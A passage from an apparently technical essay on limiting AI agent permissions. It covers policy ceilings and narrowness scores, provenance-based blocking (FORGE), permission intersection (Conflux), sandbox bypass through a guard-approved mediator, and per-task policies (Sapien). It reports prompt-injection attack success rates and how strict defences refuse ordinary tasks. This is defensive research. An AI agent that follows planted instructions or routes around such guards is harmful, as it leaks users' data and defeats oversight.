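An organisation can also approve a maximum policy in advance and reject anything that exceeds it. The agent and its users can then change the working policy within that limit. In OpenShell issue 1840, *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks*, zredlined proposed testing this idea with a "spike", a short experiment to find out whether it works. The proposal excluded building a production check at that stage.

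The experiment looks for an action *x* such that

candidate allows *x*, and maximum does not allow *x*

An action consists of a program, host, port, type of connection, method and path. OpenShell's prover uses Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for an action that the candidate allows but the ceiling does not. If Z3 finds one, the action shows the reviewer or the agent where the candidate exceeds the ceiling. If no such action exists, the candidate is within the ceiling.

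A proposal can pass this check and still be much broader than the task needs. Suppose the ceiling lets GitHub's command-line program read anything under `/repos/NVIDIA/`, and the current policy lets it read only issue 123. If the agent needs issue 456 but asks to read everything under `/repos/NVIDIA/`, the request passes because it is within the ceiling.

The experiment therefore also scores what a proposal would add to the current policy. OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike* assigns 1 point to an exact new permission. A wildcard in one part of the path adds 2 points, and one that covers everything below a folder adds 6. Replacing inspected web requests with a raw connection adds 8. A cautious budget allows 1 point in total.

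| Proposal | Within the ceiling? | Score | Within a budget of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read issue 456 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Read every issue in the same repository | Yes | 3 | No |
| Read everything under `/repos/NVIDIA/` | Yes | 7 | No |
| Create an issue | No | 1 | Yes |

The score cannot replace the ceiling, as the last row shows. Creating an issue is a small change, but the organisation approved only reading. Likewise, adding `share.example` to a policy that already allows access to the customer records would score 1 point, because the score measures how broad a permission is, not what it allows when combined with others. The budget also applies to each update separately, so only the ceiling limits the total.

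zredlined had suggested comparing a proposal with the request that OpenShell had just refused. The version described in the write-up compares it with the current policy instead, so a precise request for something unrelated to the refusal still scores 1.

If either policy contains a feature the experiment cannot model, the check returns "unsupported", and OpenShell's developers require software that uses the check to treat this result as a failure. This is safe but considerably limits the check, because the unsupported features included deny rules and controls on MCP tools. For example, an organisation whose ceiling allowed all access to a host except its administration pages could not have used the check.

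### Narrowing by the origin of data

A policy can also narrow while the agent works, depending on what it has read. FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. Before the action runs, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. One rule denies an action if all three of these hold:

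1. It sends information outside the organisation.
2. It depends, directly or through other steps, on untrusted input.
3. It depends on sensitive data.

The researchers tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. They ran each of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times using GPT-4o, now an old model. In every configuration below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

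| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of tools chosen for the request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, data-provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, information-flow control | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The *information-flow control* policy labels data as trusted or untrusted and as confidential or not, and the labels spread to whatever the agent does next. Once untrusted text has entered the agent's context, the policy blocks any action with consequences. The *data-provenance* policy checks each action to see whether the user requested that effect and whether values such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. This more precise check let the agent complete almost twice as many ordinary tasks, though still about a quarter fewer than with no added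 defence. The difference between 0.9% and 0.6% is within the variation between runs. The simple list of tools let through more attacks but reduced task completion less, so some operators might reasonably prefer it for low-risk work.

FORGE tracks the origin of data but not of rules. It treats the policy as what its user wants, even if a bad merge has opened `share.example`. Tracking the origin of rules solves a different problem, so an agent may need both.

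Tracking the data could still catch the dangerous combination in the monthly-report example. The three-part rule would block an upload of customer records if planted text had influenced the upload, but not if the agent made it by mistake with no untrusted text involved. If the operator removed the condition about untrusted input, the rule would cover mistakes too, but it would also block the finished report, which depends on the same records.

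### Intersecting the permissions of everyone involved

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, avoid writing a separate policy about data. Their system, published in November, finds everyone whose information influenced an action and allows the action only if each of them could have performed it. If *X* is that set of people,

Permitted(*X*) = the actions that every member of *X* may perform

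Adding someone to *X* can only shrink the permitted set or leave it the same. Conflux takes the permissions from the organisation's existing access controls.

In the researchers' example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from a report that Ben wrote. Both have influenced the update, so both need permission to make it. If Ben lacks permission, Conflux blocks the update, even if his report is accurate. Conflux doesn't have to check the report for hostile instructions.

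The order of work now matters, because an agent that reads Ben's report may lose permissions that it needs for a different job. It can avoid this by finishing that job first. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose planning tasks with this in mind, but have tested such planning only on small formal models.

They prove that no action goes beyond the permissions of anyone who influenced it, if five conditions hold:

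1. Every action with outside effects goes through the check.
2. The records include everyone who influenced the action.
3. The software applies the intersection rule correctly.
4. The software checks permissions again just before acting, and performs exactly the action it checked.
5. The set of people is known and not empty.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A message relay could influence the agent by passing on one person's message and holding back another's, but the records would list only the author of the message that arrived. The theorem also covers only the kind of action, not its details. If everyone involved may upload files, the theorem does not prevent an upload of the wrong file. Conflux leaves that to separate checks.

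A strict rule has fewer drawbacks with better records. The study compared three ways of deciding whose permissions to check on 351 constructed cases, without using a language model. The task could be done safely in 208 cases, and 48 were open to abuse.

| Whose permissions the software checks | Safe tasks wrongly refused | Vulnerable cases in which an unsafe action got through |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
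| Everyone who might have written the data | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did contribute, from authenticated records | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The same should apply to rules. If the software knows only which team a settings file belongs to, a cautious merge has to limit each rule in the file to the permissions shared by every member who could have written that rule. If each rule has a verified author, the merge can apply only that author's limits. Conflux's effect on real work is still unknown because its AgentDojo runs involved only reading information, not taking actions with outside effects.

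### An exception around the sandbox

A strict layer offers no protection if another part of the system can bypass it. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) combined a guard that checks an agent's proposed actions with a sandbox that has no network access. Some tasks required the agent to upload a report, so one configuration included a mediator outside the sandbox that sent any request the guard had approved. The researchers ran 110 trials on a small set of tasks and 300 on a larger one, then examined the resulting files and messages instead of relying on the defences' own logs.

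| Configuration | Harmful results under attack, small and large set | Ordinary tasks completed, small and large set |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 of 14; 12 of 36 | 8 of 8; 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox alone | 0 of 14; 0 of 36 | 6 of 8; 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14; 4 of 36 | 8 of 8; 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented every observed harm, but it also blocked every upload that the ordinary tasks required. The mediator allowed those uploads again but also allowed some of the harm, because the guard had approved the destination without checking whether the content included a secret.

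With the mediator, the guard's approval was enough to send an upload request that the sandbox would have refused, even though the two layers appeared to combine by intersection. An operator who wants a merge that only narrows access has to check both the rule that combines the layers and any such exceptions to it.

The study used one local model and repeated each task only twice, so the counts say little about how often this happens elsewhere.

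### Blocked work and new permissions

A merge that can only narrow access lets every policy author block a tool, even unintentionally. In the table of composed policies, the agent loses the ability to read customer records because the file-sharing provider did not list that tool. The provider had no objection to the tool, but no reason to list it either, since it is unrelated to file sharing. With ten providers, each listing only its own tools, the intersection would probably be empty.

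The usual remedy is to limit each author's veto to its own subject. If the provider's policy didn't mention customer records, the merge would treat the omission as consent, much as AWS treats an unset limit as an allow. The provider could still restrict uploads to its service. Anything missing from the operator's list would still be denied, so an omission by the provider could never grant access. This arrangement also depends on knowing which author wrote each rule.

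Another objection is that nobody can list in advance everything a long task will need. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by creating a new policy for each task. A language model writes the policy at the start and is given only the user's request and the tool descriptions, not the emails or web pages that might contain planted instructions. If the user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the policy makes the agent list the transactions first. It then allows a payment only to a sender on that list and for the matching amount.

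Sapien can also leave part of a policy blank. If a user asks an agent to do the tasks on a web page, the first policy allows the agent only to fetch that page. Sapien then writes the rest of the policy from the page's contents. The agent gains permissions as it works, but only from a source the user named. Someone who can edit that page can add tasks that Sapien will permit.

Across four models, agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy. The researchers also assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy still allowed any way to reach the attacker's goal. The policy ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. These figures are not comparable with FORGE's, which count attacks that succeeded against a working model.

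The results are good evidence that a strict policy need not block much work if it fits the task. But a language model writes the policy, and a vague request produces a broad one. Mellafe Zuvic's rule against model-written policies would forbid this approach. An organisation could reduce the risk of overly broad policies by setting its own limit on the access that Sapien's policies can grant.

A refusal can even help an agent complete its task if the agent learns the reason. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on simulated customer service, where agents have to follow an airline's or a shop's rules. When FORGE blocked forbidden steps and explained why, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. A blocked agent could correct its mistake before it changed a booking. This benefit depends on the rules being right, because an agent can't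 complete a task if a rule forbids something the task requires.

When a task needs new access, someone has to widen a layer, as a developer does in OpenShell by approving an agent's proposal. This works with a narrowing merge if the approval changes the operator's own layer, where the operator is responsible for the change. Access then grows only when someone authorized to grant it edits a rule, not when someone attaches another layer.
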